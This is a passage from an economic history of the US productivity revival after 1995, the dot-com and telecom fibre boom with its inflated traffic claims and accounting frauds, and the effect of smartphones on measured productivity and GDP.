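| All four | 6.8 | 0.77 | 11 |

Software makers had three times the revenue of chipmakers, but their efficiency gains added only about a quarter as much to growth. Ranking the branches by revenue almost reverses their order by contribution to growth.

The 1.4% that Crafts gave for 1974–90 is too low for the same reason. The full share was 4.0%, which implies that the industry's TFP grew by about 7% a year, not 19%. An observer in 1987 who knew the full share and guessed that TFP was growing by 10% a year would have overestimated the industry's direct contribution.

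The four branches' sales rose from 5.2% of business output in 1991–95 to 6.8% in 1996–2001. If their TFP had kept growing at its earlier rate, the larger share would have raised their contribution from 0.41 to about 0.53 percentage points. The rest of the increase to 0.77 came from faster TFP growth, nearly all of it in chips.

Oliner and Sichel inferred those gains from chip prices, which fell relative to other prices about twice as fast after 1995 as in the years just before. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh (2007), in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence*, attributed the faster decline to stronger competition, which led chipmakers to release a new generation of chips every two years instead of every three.

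Prices can also fall because a company accepts a smaller profit margin. The economist Ana Aizcorbe checked this for Intel, the largest maker of microprocessors. Intel's prices fell by an average of 24.5% a quarter from 1993 to 1999, and would have fallen by 21% a quarter if its margins had not changed, so most of the fall reflected lower costs.

### Comparing makers, heavy users and other industries

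Growth accounting assumes that computers earned back their cost, so it cannot show whether customers gained from them. Economists tested this by comparing industries that used a lot of information technology with industries that used little.

Stiroh, in *Investing in Information Technology* (2001), grouped 61 American industries by how heavily they used information technology. He treated the two industries that made computers, chips and communication equipment separately, because their gains would have dominated the comparison. He counted an industry as a heavy user if information technology made up more than 3.8% of its capital, the median in 1995. By 1999 the share was 38.6% in telephone companies and 0.4% on farms.

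He ranked industries by their technology in 1995 and looked at their productivity after that year. An industry that is doing well may buy more computers because it can afford them. Using the 1995 figure reduces this problem but does not remove it, because firms may also invest when they expect to do well.

This table weights industries by employment, and leaves out four that lacked the necessary data:

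| | Number of industries | Growth of output per worker, 1987–95 (% a year) | 1995–99 (% a year) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makers | 2 | 8.24 | 11.90 | +3.66 |
| Heavy users | 26 | 1.24 | 2.61 | +1.37 |
| All others | 29 | 0.98 | 1.11 | +0.13 |

Productivity growth more than doubled in industries that used computers heavily, but barely improved in the others. Stiroh acknowledged that the economic boom had helped, but a boom could explain the difference only if it had favoured the industries that owned the most computers.

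Some of the gain may be a measurement error, because stockbrokers and investment companies recorded some of the largest improvements and statisticians have trouble measuring what they produce. The study also measured output per worker, which includes the effect of more capital per worker. It is good evidence that computers helped the firms that bought them, but it cannot show that the gains exceeded what the computers cost.

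*Is IT Driving the U.S. Productivity Revival?* (Stiroh 2001) named wholesale and retail trade among the heavy investors in IT. That year the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of a consulting firm, compared 59 sectors and found that six accounted for nearly all of the net rise in productivity growth after 1995: retail, wholesale, securities trading, telecommunications, semiconductors and computer manufacturing.

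McKinsey's researchers attributed much of the productivity growth in retail to competition from Walmart. Walmart used technology heavily, but it also had very large stores, efficient warehouses and low prices, and rivals had to copy its methods to survive. On this account, a shop that bought computers without adopting the other methods would have gained much less.

McKinsey's finding and Stiroh's can both be true, even though productivity growth sped up in 38 of Stiroh's 61 industries. In an economy of ten equal-sized industries, for example, productivity growth might rise by three percentage points in two industries, rise by one point in four and fall by one point in the other four. Productivity growth in the whole economy would then rise by 0.6 points. Six industries would have sped up, but the top two would account for the entire net gain, because the changes in the other eight cancel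 out.

### Gordon's doubts

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, was the best-known sceptic. In 1998 he argued that computers had added little to productivity, and pointed out that productivity growth had slowed between 1993 and 1997 in industries outside manufacturing, which had most of the computers. By 2000 the figures had improved so much that he had to explain a revival. He attributed a good part of it to the business cycle and the rest to making computers and to owning more of them. He found no sign that TFP had risen in the rest of the economy.

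The next few years of data seemed at first to support him. Using figures up to 1999, Oliner and Sichel estimated that TFP growth outside the chip and computer industries had risen by 0.31 points since the early 1990s. Adding 2000 reduced the rise to 0.26 points, and adding 2001, a recession year, reduced it to 0.06.

Oliner and Sichel replied that an average over 1995 to 2001 would understate the trend, because the economy was in the middle of an expansion in 1995 and near the bottom of a recession in 2001. They also noted that output per hour rose by 2% during 2001, much more than is normal in a recession.

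Later figures were evidence against Gordon's view. Jorgenson and colleagues estimated that TFP growth outside technology production added 0.14 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 1973–95, 0.42 in 1995–2000 and 0.77 in 2000–05. The contribution rose after the boom of the late 1990s ended, when it should have faded if the boom alone had caused the earlier gains.

Still, those figures do not show that computers caused the gains, and Gordon kept a narrower version of his argument. In 2004 he accepted that the data were strong but called several of the causes temporary. For example, the Internet could be invented only once, and firms had bought many computers because they feared old ones would fail at the start of 2000.

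### Productivity growth after technology spending fell

Technology spending fell sharply soon after the dot-com and telecommunications boom ended in 2000. Adjusted for prices, American investment in computers, software and communication equipment grew by 22% a year from 1995 to 2000, but by less than 2% a year over the next five years. Prices fell by about 7% a year in the first period and 4% in the second, so spending in dollars went from growing by roughly 15% a year to shrinking by about 2%.

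Productivity growth did not fall with it. Jorgenson and colleagues prepared accounts for the whole private economy, including housing and durable goods such as cars, so their figures differ somewhat from Oliner and Sichel's:

| Source of labour productivity growth (points a year) | 1973–95 | 1995–2000 | 2000–05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More information technology capital per hour worked | 0.40 | 1.01 | 0.63 |
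| More of all other capital per hour worked | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Better-qualified labour | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| TFP growth in making information technology | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| All other TFP growth | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Total | 1.49 | 2.70 | 3.09 |

The total of the two technology rows fell from 1.59 points to 1.03. It did not fall further because a firm's stock of machines keeps growing as long as it buys more than it scraps, even if its purchases have stopped increasing. Information technology still accounted for a third of productivity growth after 2000, though it made up less than 5% of output.

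The rise in other capital per hour is misleading because it came from hours worked no longer growing, not from higher investment. Hours had grown by 2% a year in the late 1990s but fell slightly between 2000 and 2005, as did total business investment. This row rose by 0.45 points, more than the total did, so without that rise productivity growth would have been about the same as in the late 1990s.

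Even that would have been surprising after technology's contribution fell so much. The main thing left to explain is why all other TFP growth nearly doubled.

### Delayed payoff, cost-cutting or the business cycle

Firms may have only begun to benefit in the 2000s from the computers they bought in the 1990s. This would fit Brynjolfsson and Hitt's finding that the measured return to computers was several times as large over seven years as over one. Susanto Basu and John Fernald found a similar delay across industries. Those that built up their technology fastest in the 1990s tended to have the largest improvements in TFP growth in the 2000s.

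Another explanation for productivity growth after 2000 is that falling profits led firms to cut costs. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, concluded that this restructuring had probably raised productivity growth. They did not expect it to continue, because firms cannot repeat the gain from dismissing their least useful staff.

One recalculation of productivity growth included intangible capital, such as new business processes and staff training, which national accounts mostly leave out. In this version, growth was slower after 2000 and faster in the late 1990s than in the standard figures.

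For example, suppose a firm has 100 workers in 1999, of whom 90 serve customers and 10 redesign its warehouses. Statisticians count the work of the 90 as output, but not the redesign. In 2002 the firm ends the project and moves the 10 back to serving customers. Its measured output per worker rises by 11%, even if the new warehouses are no better than the old ones, because the 1999 figures understated its productivity.

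The business cycle probably also raised productivity growth, because firms coming out of a recession usually increase output before they hire. But this effect tends to be brief. The recession ended in late 2001, and Fernald, then at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, later dated the end of fast productivity growth to about 2004, which is rather late for a normal rebound.

He also found that the slowdown was concentrated in industries that made or heavily used information technology. This favours the delayed-payoff explanation, since a general round of cost-cutting should have ended everywhere at about the same time. But many of the heaviest users were also under the most pressure to cut costs, so the finding isn't conclusive. Both explanations are probably partly right, and nobody has convincingly measured how much each contributed.

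Evidence from factories is less favourable to computers. In a 2014 study of American manufacturing that excluded computer makers, Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three co-authors found little sign that productivity had grown faster in computer-heavy industries after the late 1990s. Where output per worker had grown faster, it was because output had fallen but employment had fallen more quickly. If computers had made these factories much more efficient, one would expect lower prices and higher sales.

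This seriously weakens the idea that computers raised productivity wherever firms used them. It weakens the account of the revival as a whole less, because most computers were in services, and retail and wholesale trade provided much of the productivity gain.

### How late the revival appeared in official figures

Economists at the time had much worse data than the tables above suggest. In February 1997 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that productivity had grown by 0.8% in 1996, too little to suggest a revival. A year later it had raised the estimate to 1.9%, mainly because a new survey showed that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought. By 2007 the estimate for 1996 was 2.7%.

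In January 1997 the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on the economy, expected productivity to grow by 1.2% a year over the next decade. By January 2001 it expected 2.7%. Technology spending was about to fall, so an observer who relied on sales would have become pessimistic just as the official forecast peaked, but the official forecast was the better guide for the next few years.

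The end of the revival was also hard to see at the time. In February 2007, Jorgenson and colleagues saw little evidence that it was over. They forecast productivity growth of 2.5% a year for the next decade, with 1.4% as their pessimistic case, while Gordon expected about 2%. By Fernald's dating, the fast growth had ended about three years earlier. Actual growth over the next decade was closer to the pessimistic case.

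## Internet revenue, traffic claims and excess fibre, 1995 to 2002

The technology boom that ended in 2000 was largely a bet on the internet. Until the end of 1994, the US government funded the internet's backbone, the long-distance lines that connect its local networks. Private companies then took over and began selling access, advertising and goods. Their revenue grew very fast from almost nothing. A mistaken claim about internet traffic encouraged telecommunications companies to lay far more fibre-optic cable than their customers needed.

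### Revenue from advertising and shopping

Websites sold their first banner advertisements in 1994. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade group, has published US totals for online advertising revenue, compiled by the accounting firm PwC, since 1996. The Census Bureau began measuring online retail sales in the last quarter of 1999, and FRED publishes its figures in *E-Commerce Retail Sales* (2026) and *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026).

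| Year | Online advertising ($ billion) | Advertising as a share of GDP | Online retail sales ($ billion) | Online share of retail sales, last quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 0.27 | 0.003% | – | – |
| 1997 | 0.91 | 0.01% | – | – |
| 1998 | 1.92 | 0.02% | – | – |
| 1999 | 4.62 | 0.05% | – | 0.6% |
| 2000 | 8.09 | 0.08% | 27.2 | 1.0% |
| 2001 | 7.13 | 0.07% | 33.5 | 1.2% |
| 2002 | 6.01 | 0.05% | 43.5 | 1.5% |
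| 2003 | 7.27 | 0.06% | 55.7 | 1.9% |

Internet advertising revenue grew by about 135% a year from 1996 to 2000, then fell by 26% in two years. It passed its old peak in 2004 and exceeded 0.1% of GDP in 2006. In 2025, 31 years after the first online ad was sold, revenue was $294.6 billion (IAB, *Internet Advertising Revenue Report*, 2026), or just under 1% of GDP.

Online shopping kept growing through the crash, by 23% in 2001 and 30% in 2002. Someone who judged the internet in 2002 only by its advertising revenue, which was shrinking, would have thought it was in decline.

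Retail sales include the full price of the goods, so they overstate the internet's own revenue. *The Emerging Digital Economy* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 1998) reported that Amazon's sales rose from less than $16 million in 1996 to $148 million in 1997. Amazon spent about four-fifths of its 1997 revenue on buying the books it sold.

Some online sales replaced offline ones. Cisco, which makes the equipment that directs internet traffic, took just over $100 million of orders online in 1996 and was selling online at an annual rate of $3.2 billion by the end of 1997. Its total sales were only about $6.4 billion in its 1997 financial year, so much of the increase must have come from customers who had previously ordered by phone or fax.

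### The "Internet economy" totals

Researchers at the University of Texas, funded by Cisco, published much larger figures. In June 1999 they estimated that the "Internet economy" had revenue of $301 billion in 1998. They later reported $524 billion for 1999 and projected $830 billion for 2000. These figures equal 3.3%, 5.4% and 8.1% of GDP.

The researchers added up four groups of sales. The first was internet access and equipment, including personal computers and servers. The second was software and consulting for websites. The third was intermediaries, such as online travel agents, brokers and sites that sold advertising. The fourth was everything other companies sold online, such as Dell's computers and airlines' tickets. The researchers tried to remove overlaps between the groups, but they still counted the whole price of a plane ticket, most of which pays for aircraft, fuel and crew.

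By Oliner and Sichel's figures, combined American sales of chips, computers, software and communication equipment averaged about 5% of GDP in 1996–2001. An Internet economy of 8% of GDP would have been bigger than that. The Internet economy totals were a fair measure of how much business involved the internet, but a poor measure of how much existed because of it.

### Forecasts of online trade

Forecasts from before the peak of the boom were often reasonable or too low. The U.S. Commerce Department's 1998 report cited a projection that 1.6 million households would subscribe to cable internet by 2000, and about 3.6 million did. It also quoted experts who thought a billion people might be online by 2005, which was almost exactly right. A year later the department wrote that electronic commerce had grown "beyond almost everyone's expectations".

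The 1998 report's best-known forecast was that businesses would trade $300 billion of goods a year with each other over the internet by 2002. Nobody can say for certain whether they did. Census surveys put electronic sales by American manufacturers and wholesalers at about $1.1 trillion in 2002, but that figure includes orders over older private networks, which carried much of this trade.

Forecasts made near the peak were too high. In September 1999 Forrester Research, a market research firm, predicted that American consumers would spend $184 billion online in 2004. The Census Bureau counted about $72 billion. Forrester's figure included leisure travel and the Census Bureau's did not, but adding perhaps $50 billion for travel would still leave the total about a third below the forecast.

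Forecasters may have become more confident because early growth had beaten their expectations. They also relied on comparisons that made the internet look uniquely fast. The Commerce Department wrote that radio had taken 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet four. But the radio count appears to start in the 1890s, long before regular broadcasting began in 1920, whereas the internet count starts when it opened to the general public, more than two decades after researchers built its first network.

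### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The 1998 report also helped to spread the most influential statistic of the boom, that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days. Its introduction stated this as fact. Six pages later, the report attributed the figure to UUNET, one of the largest backbone companies, owned by the telephone company WorldCom.

Andrew Odlyzko, who later studied the railway mania, was then a mathematician at AT&T, a competitor of WorldCom. In *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) traced the Commerce Department's figure to a paper by the software company Inktomi, which had credited it to Mike O'Dell of UUNET.

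The claim that internet traffic was doubling about every three months seemed more reliable as more people repeated it. In April 1998 the Associated Press attributed it to the government. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote in a book published in 2000 that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange, where networks connect to each other, said that its traffic doubled every hundred days or so. The exchange's own website showed that doubling had taken roughly twice as long.

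Odlyzko, in *Internet growth myths*, estimated the traffic on American backbones in December of each year:

| Year | Traffic (terabytes a month) |
|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.0 |
| 1992 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 16.3 |
| 1996 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 |

Internet traffic grew about 92-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, doubling every 112 days. The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days was therefore close to the truth for those two years. Over the next four years, traffic grew by roughly 90% to 120% a year, about as fast as in the early 1990s.

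Traffic that doubles every 100 days doubles almost 11 times in three years and grows about 2,000-fold, while traffic that doubles once a year grows eightfold. Internet traffic was 1,500 terabytes a month at the end of 1996, so the claim that it doubled every 100 days implied about 3 million terabytes a month at the end of 1999. Odlyzko's estimate was 10,000 to 16,000, so the claim was too high by a factor of about 200 to 300.

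The figures up to 1994 are careful measurements from the government's network, but later figures are extrapolations from limited evidence, because private companies rarely published their traffic data. RHK, a consulting firm, estimated that traffic was growing by about 200% a year, while J.P. Morgan and McKinsey, like Odlyzko, estimated about 100%. Even RHK's rate would have produced only 27-fold growth in three years.

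Anyone could have tested the claim with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* (2000) that if traffic had doubled every three months since 1994, each user would have been receiving 1.5 million bits per second around the clock, even on a generous assumption of 500 million users. Most users had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

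### Capacity and traffic

The public may have misunderstood UUNET's executives. In a follow-up message in 2010, Odlyzko concluded that O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another senior executive, had mostly been talking about the capacity of UUNET's own network, meaning the most data it could carry, rather than the traffic it actually carried. At a conference in 1998, the engineer Bob Lucky asked Sidgmore about traffic growth, and Sidgmore answered about capacity without either of them noticing.

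But UUNET's claims about capacity were not believable either. At the end of 2000, O'Dell wrote that traffic was doubling each year while capacity grew eightfold. UUNET said in early 2001 that it had enough high-speed line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles. Dividing that by eight for each of the previous six years gives a network of about one mile at the end of 1994. That mile would have equalled only about 400 miles of the slower lines then common, which would not have crossed the country once. (Odlyzko's slides make it an eighth of a mile, because they count seven years of growth.)

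Capacity grew faster than traffic, though by much less than UUNET claimed. On the Swiss academic network's line to the United States, traffic grew by 88% a year from May 1996 to February 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. Over the whole period, traffic grew about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the line was about a fifth as full at the end as at the start.

Some of this spare capacity was useful, because data arrives faster on a line that is mostly empty. But adding capacity did not by itself produce lasting extra demand. When the Swiss network tripled the line's capacity in December 1998, traffic rose briefly and then returned to its usual growth rate.

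### Why insiders did not correct the claim

Many experienced engineers knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. They could see how much data their own networks exchanged with UUNET's, and equipment suppliers told them roughly what UUNET was buying. Odlyzko's *off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth myths* (2010) collected their explanations for staying quiet. Some did not want to criticise a colleague in front of outsiders. Managers at Genuity, a smaller backbone company, feared that publishing its slower growth would make it seem to be losing customers. Others found the claim useful when they asked their bosses for money to expand.

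As late as 2000, AT&T's internet unit was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. Odlyzko persuaded its staff that the true figure was about twofold. AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, so this meant the company was gaining market share instead of losing it. Yet many of the staff seemed disappointed, because they had believed in the internet's promise and the claim that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get resources.

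In *Bubbles, gullibility, and other challenges for economics, psychology, sociology, and information sciences* (2010), Odlyzko named gullibility as the main cause of bubbles. The engineers' replies suggest that incentives mattered at least as much, since many of the people best placed to correct mistaken claims about traffic growth had reasons not to. New entrants had better grounds for believing them, because traffic at a small company could easily grow tenfold in a year.

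### From the claim to unused fibre

In late 2000 James Crowe, head of the network builder Level 3, cited traffic doubling every three or four months as proof that American fibre could not possibly meet demand for the next few years. Such growth could justify almost any construction plan. Even a company that distrusted the claim and built for only 1% of the three-year growth it implied would have expanded its capacity 20-fold, while traffic that doubled each year required only an eightfold expansion.

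Several companies built national networks at the same time, and each planned to win a large share of the market. If five companies each build enough capacity to carry 40% of all traffic, together they build twice what the market needs, even if their traffic forecast is correct. Forecasters of railway traffic in the 1840s probably made a similar mistake by counting the same traffic more than once.

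Even a correct traffic forecast would have been a poor revenue forecast, because the price of carrying data was falling, as the price of computing had fallen before it. New equipment made transmission much cheaper, and competition between networks with a lot of unused capacity pushed prices down further.

Equipment makers helped pay for the construction by lending to their own customers. Lucent, the largest American manufacturer, had committed about $8 billion in loans and guarantees by late 2000. It had agreed to lend up to $2 billion to one young company, Winstar. A manufacturer that lends a customer $100 million to buy its equipment can record $100 million of sales immediately, but it gets the cash only if the customer later earns enough to repay.

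Network companies also traded capacity with each other. Suppose two companies each sell the other $100 million of network capacity for 20 years. The payments cancel out, so neither gains any cash. But each might record its $100 million sale as revenue immediately and spread the cost of its $100 million purchase over 20 years, at $5 million a year. Before counting the cost of the capacity it sold, each would report $95 million of extra profit in the first year. A swap could be legitimate if each company needed the other's routes, but some had little purpose besides raising reported revenue.

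Estimates of how much American long-distance fibre was in use in 2001 and 2002 ranged from under 3% to about 10%, partly because they measured different things. For example, a company might have connected equipment to only 10 of the 100 strands in a cable, and that equipment might use a quarter of what each strand could carry. Then 10% of the strands would be in use, but only 2.5% of the cable's potential capacity.

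These percentages exaggerate the waste. Digging a trench costs much more than adding fibre to the cable, so it makes sense to lay spare strands even with a cautious demand forecast. But investors had lent money expecting customers to fill the networks soon, and the companies could not pay the interest.

Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001 after Lucent refused to lend it more. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables and traded capacity heavily, followed in January 2002. WorldCom's bankruptcy filing in July 2002 was the largest in American history at the time. Business investment in communication equipment fell by more than a quarter between 2000 and 2002, and Lucent's revenue fell from $38 billion in 1999 to $12 billion in 2002.

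### Real, circular and false revenue

Most revenue from online shopping was real, in the sense that customers paid with their own money and kept buying after the crash.

Sales that Lucent financed were circular, because Lucent supplied the money its customers paid with. The revenue was therefore poor evidence of demand, although it was not fraudulent, since the equipment existed and worked. Some advertising was circular in a looser way, because internet start-ups spent their investors' money on advertisements on other internet companies' sites, and those sites' growing revenue then attracted more investors. Nobody knows how much of the $8.1 billion spent on internet advertising in 2000 came from start-ups in this way, but the end of their spending explains part of the 26% fall that followed.

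False revenue is revenue that a company should never have recorded. ClickZ's *IAB: Online Ad Rebound Underway* reported that PwC had reduced the industry's advertising totals after AOL, a large internet access company, corrected its accounts. The cuts were $138 million for 2000 and $77 million for 2001, or between 1% and 2% of each total. False revenue was more common among telecommunications companies. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission accused Qwest of improperly recording $3.8 billion of revenue between 1999 and 2002, much of it from one-off sales of capacity and equipment. Qwest paid a $250 million penalty without admitting wrongdoing.

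WorldCom's fraud mostly involved recording billions of dollars of ordinary expenses as investment, which made the company look profitable. Investigators also found about $1 billion of improper revenue, against total revenue of more than $30 billion a year. Anyone who knew WorldCom's true revenue would still have been misled about whether it made money.

At the time, outsiders had trouble telling circular revenue from real revenue because total sales did not separate the two. The best clues were manufacturers' disclosures about loans to customers and a comparison of reported sales with cash received.

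### The internet after the crash

People kept using the internet after the companies failed, and American productivity growth stayed fast until about 2004. New owners bought the fibre cheaply or took it out of bankruptcy without its debts. If 5% of a network's capacity is in use and traffic doubles every year, the network will be full in a little over four years. In practice the surplus lasted longer, because newer equipment let each strand carry more.

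Online retail's share of American retail sales rose slowly and steadily from 2.0% in early 2004 to 4.2% in early 2010 and 10.0% in early 2019. The pandemic pushed it from 11.9% to 16.3% in one quarter of 2020. It fell to 14.2% by spring 2022, then rose again.

U.S. online sales reached $347.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Online Retail Sales Hit $347.3 Billion as Q3 Growth Slows* (2026). They rose 10.4% from a year earlier, while all retail sales rose 5.6%. Online shops took nearly 18% of U.S. retail spending, according to PYMNTS' *eCommerce Captures Nearly a Third of US Retail Sales Growth* (2026).

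This measure leaves out some of the businesses that the internet changed most. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Quarterly Retail E-Commerce Sales 1st Quarter 2026* (2026) excludes online travel services, stockbrokers and ticket agencies, because the bureau does not classify them as retailers.

### Direction, date and profits

Observers in the late 1990s were mostly right about direction. People did move their shopping, advertising and entertainment online, and traffic did keep growing.

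Forecasts and extrapolations from this period were much less accurate about dates. Online retail's share of retail sales rose from 0.6% to 1.0% during 2000. If it had kept rising by two-thirds a year, it would have reached 10% in the middle of 2005, almost 14 years before it did. The Commerce Department's 1998 report forecast that several hundred satellites would provide fast internet access everywhere on earth by 2002. Teledesic, the company with the most ambitious plan, stopped work that year, and SpaceX's Starlink began offering such a service only in 2020.

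They were also often wrong about who would earn the money. The fibre companies' shareholders lost nearly everything, while later businesses such as video streaming benefited from the cheap capacity. ClickZ's *The Internet Ad Year in Review* reported that ten companies took 71% of online advertising revenue at the end of 1998; AOL and Yahoo were among the leaders. Google, which came to dominate search advertising, sold its first advertisement in 2000. Search advertising helped start the recovery in late 2002 and made up 39% of online advertising revenue in 2025.

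Even investors who chose a company that lasted could do badly. Cisco's yearly revenue tripled between 2000 and 2025, but its share price did not pass its March 2000 peak until December 2025.

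## Smartphones and the mobile internet during a productivity slowdown

IBM sold a phone with a touchscreen and email in 1994, but smartphones became a mass product only after Apple released the iPhone in June 2007. Sales grew very fast over the next decade, while American productivity grew slowly. Some economists took this as a sign that the statistics did not capture the benefits of smartphones.

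### Revenue from phones, apps and advertising

Worldwide smartphone sales grew 31% a year between 2010 and 2016, from 297 million to 1.5 billion phones, according to figures in *GDP-B* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2023). At an average price of about $300, the phones sold in 2016 cost about $450 billion in total, or 0.6% of world GDP.

Apple's accounts, which run to September each year, and the Interactive Advertising Bureau's totals give a longer record:

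| Year | iPhone revenue, worldwide ($ billion) | As a share of US GDP | US mobile advertising ($ billion) | As a share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 7 | 0.05% | – | – |
| 2010 | 25 | 0.2% | 0.6 | 0.004% |
| 2012 | 80 | 0.5% | 3.4 | 0.02% |
| 2014 | 102 | 0.6% | 12.5 | 0.07% |
| 2016 | 137 | 0.7% | 36.6 | 0.2% |
| 2018 | 167 | 0.8% | 69.9 | 0.3% |

iPhone revenue grew by about 85% a year from 2008 to 2012 and by 13% a year over the next six years. The share of GDP flatters it, because most of the buyers were abroad. Americans accounted for about 35% of Apple's total sales in 2016. If they bought the same share of its iPhones, they spent about $48 billion on them, or 0.25% of GDP.

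Mobile advertising roughly doubled every year from 2010 to 2016 and passed 0.1% of GDP in 2015. Spending on apps was smaller. Apple opened its App Store in 2008, and customers worldwide spent more than $10 billion there in 2013 and more than $20 billion in 2015.

American mobile networks earned far more than any of these, but their revenue was about 1% of GDP in both 2007 and 2016. Customers switched from paying for calls and text messages to paying for data, so the large change in the services they used barely affected their spending.

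### The slowdown after 2004

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, give these growth rates for American business:

| | Labour productivity (% a year) | TFP (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1978–95 | 1.50 | 0.53 |
| 1995–2004 | 3.26 | 1.82 |
| 2004–14 | 1.44 | 0.49 |

The productivity slowdown began about three years before the iPhone went on sale, so smartphones cannot have caused it. They did not end it either, as labour productivity grew by only 0.7% a year from 2010 to 2014, while iPhone revenue quadrupled. Weak business investment after the recession explains much of this slow growth, since total factor productivity grew at least as fast in those four years as in the six before.

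### Why phone sales added little to measured productivity

Most buyers were households. National accountants treat a household's phone as consumption, so it does not raise output per hour through capital deepening as an office computer does. Many people use their own phones for work, and any resulting gain would appear as TFP growth at their employer. The standard growth accounts do not isolate smartphones, so nobody knows their peak contribution.

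Factories abroad made most of the phones. GDP excludes imports, so if an American pays $600 for a phone that cost $250 to import, only the other $350 can count towards American GDP. Efficiency gains in a factory also count towards the productivity of the country where it is located. Byrne and colleagues found that American production of computers and communication equipment fell from 2.9% of business value added in the late 1990s to 0.5% in 2014. If productivity in that industry, measured on its value added, had grown by 10% a year throughout, its direct contribution to business productivity growth would have fallen from 0.29 percentage points a year to 0.05.

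The most popular services, such as search and social networks, were free to users and paid for by advertising. National accounts treat advertising as an intermediate input, so a shoe company's payment to Facebook counts as part of the cost of its shoes. Household consumption includes nothing for the hours people spend on Facebook.

Some economists have proposed counting free media, including newspapers and television, as something households buy by watching advertisements. Byrne and colleagues reported that this would raise the level of American GDP by about 0.5%, but its growth by less than 0.01 percentage points a year. Online advertising mostly took money from older media. Its share of all advertising rose from 7% in 2004 to 27% in 2013, while total advertising remained a small and fairly stable part of the economy.

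### The case that statistics miss the gains

Smartphone cameras show how GDP can fall while people become better off. A household that used to buy a $200 camera and a $300 phone might now buy only a $300 phone with an equally good camera. It can do everything it could before and has $200 left over, but its measured spending on these goods has fallen by $200. Camera makers shipped 121 million digital cameras in 2010 and 24 million in 2016, while the number of photos people took rose about sevenfold between 2010 and 2017.

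Quality-adjusted prices would correct for this, but American statisticians began adjusting phone prices for such features only in January 2018. For imported phones, however, the adjustment hardly changes American GDP, because it raises measured consumption and imports by about the same amount.

Economists have valued free services by asking people how much they would have to be paid to go without them. In *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019) recruited a representative sample of American Facebook users in 2016 and again in 2017. Each person made a single choice between keeping Facebook and giving it up for a month in return for a set payment, which ranged from $1 to $1,000 across participants. To give participants a reason to answer honestly, the researchers carried out the choice of one in every 200 and checked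 online that those who took the money stayed off Facebook.

The median user wanted $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the samples were too small to show that the value had really fallen. A separate survey, with about 65,000 responses, asked American internet users about losing a whole category of service for a year. These choices were hypothetical, and nobody received any money:

| Median payment wanted for a year without | 2016 ($) | 2017 ($) |
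|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 14,760 | 17,530 |
| Email | 6,139 | 8,414 |
| Online maps | 2,693 | 3,648 |
| Online video | 991 | 1,173 |
| Online shopping | 634 | 842 |
| Social media | 205 | 322 |
| Music | 140 | 168 |
| Messaging | 135 | 155 |
| Sum | 25,697 | 32,252 |

The video figure was five to ten times what subscribers typically paid. If these numbers are roughly right, revenue is a very small fraction of what the services are worth.

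But the numbers have serious problems. The sum rose by about $6,600 in one year, more than 15% of the average American's disposable income, and people would probably have noticed becoming that much better off. The social media figure covers Facebook and all its rivals, yet it is lower than the $506 a year implied by the monthly Facebook payments, partly because the larger survey included people who did not use Facebook. People also tend to demand more money to give something up than they would pay to get it.

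Services that connect people are also hard to value. In a laboratory test with European students, the median participant wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month and nothing to give up Twitter. Participants explained that they used WhatsApp to arrange their lives with family and friends. Being the only person without it would be miserable, but if everyone lost it, they would all switch to something else. Adding up individual answers therefore overstates the service's total value.

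*GDP-B* converted such answers into growth rates. The simpler of its two methods multiplied $506 by Facebook's 202 million American users and added the result, $102 billion, to GDP in 2017. This raised growth since 2003 by 0.05 percentage points a year. The other method depends heavily on the price at which nobody would have wanted Facebook. An estimate of $2,152 a year adds 0.11 points to growth, while other prices tested in the paper would add from 0.01 to nearly 0.4 points.

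They also measured how much Dutch students valued their smartphone cameras by putting tamper-proof tape over the lenses. The median student wanted about €68 a month, or more than €800 a year, to go without the camera, a part that costs $20 to $35 to make. If all Dutch smartphone users valued their cameras this much, counting that value would add 0.21 percentage points a year to growth, though students probably care more about phone cameras than most people do.

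*The Digital Welfare of Nations*, by Brynjolfsson, Collis and Liaqat, is the largest study of this kind, covering nearly 40,000 people in 13 countries. It valued ten digital goods at $2.52 trillion a year, about 6% of the countries' combined GDP, according to NBER's *Estimating Consumer Welfare Gains from Free Online Services*. The United States accounted for $1.29 trillion of that total. Liaqat worked at Meta, which owns Facebook.

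### Syverson's four tests

Unmeasured gains could explain the slowdown only if they were very large and new since 2004. In *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, Syverson (2016) calculated how much output the slowdown had removed. Productivity growth in the whole economy had fallen by about 0.32 percentage points a quarter, which compounds over the 43 quarters to September 2015 to 15% of GDP, or $2.7 trillion a year. To offset this, unmeasured new benefits would have to be worth $8,400 for every American. The published version, Syverson (2017), raised the total to $3 trillion or more.

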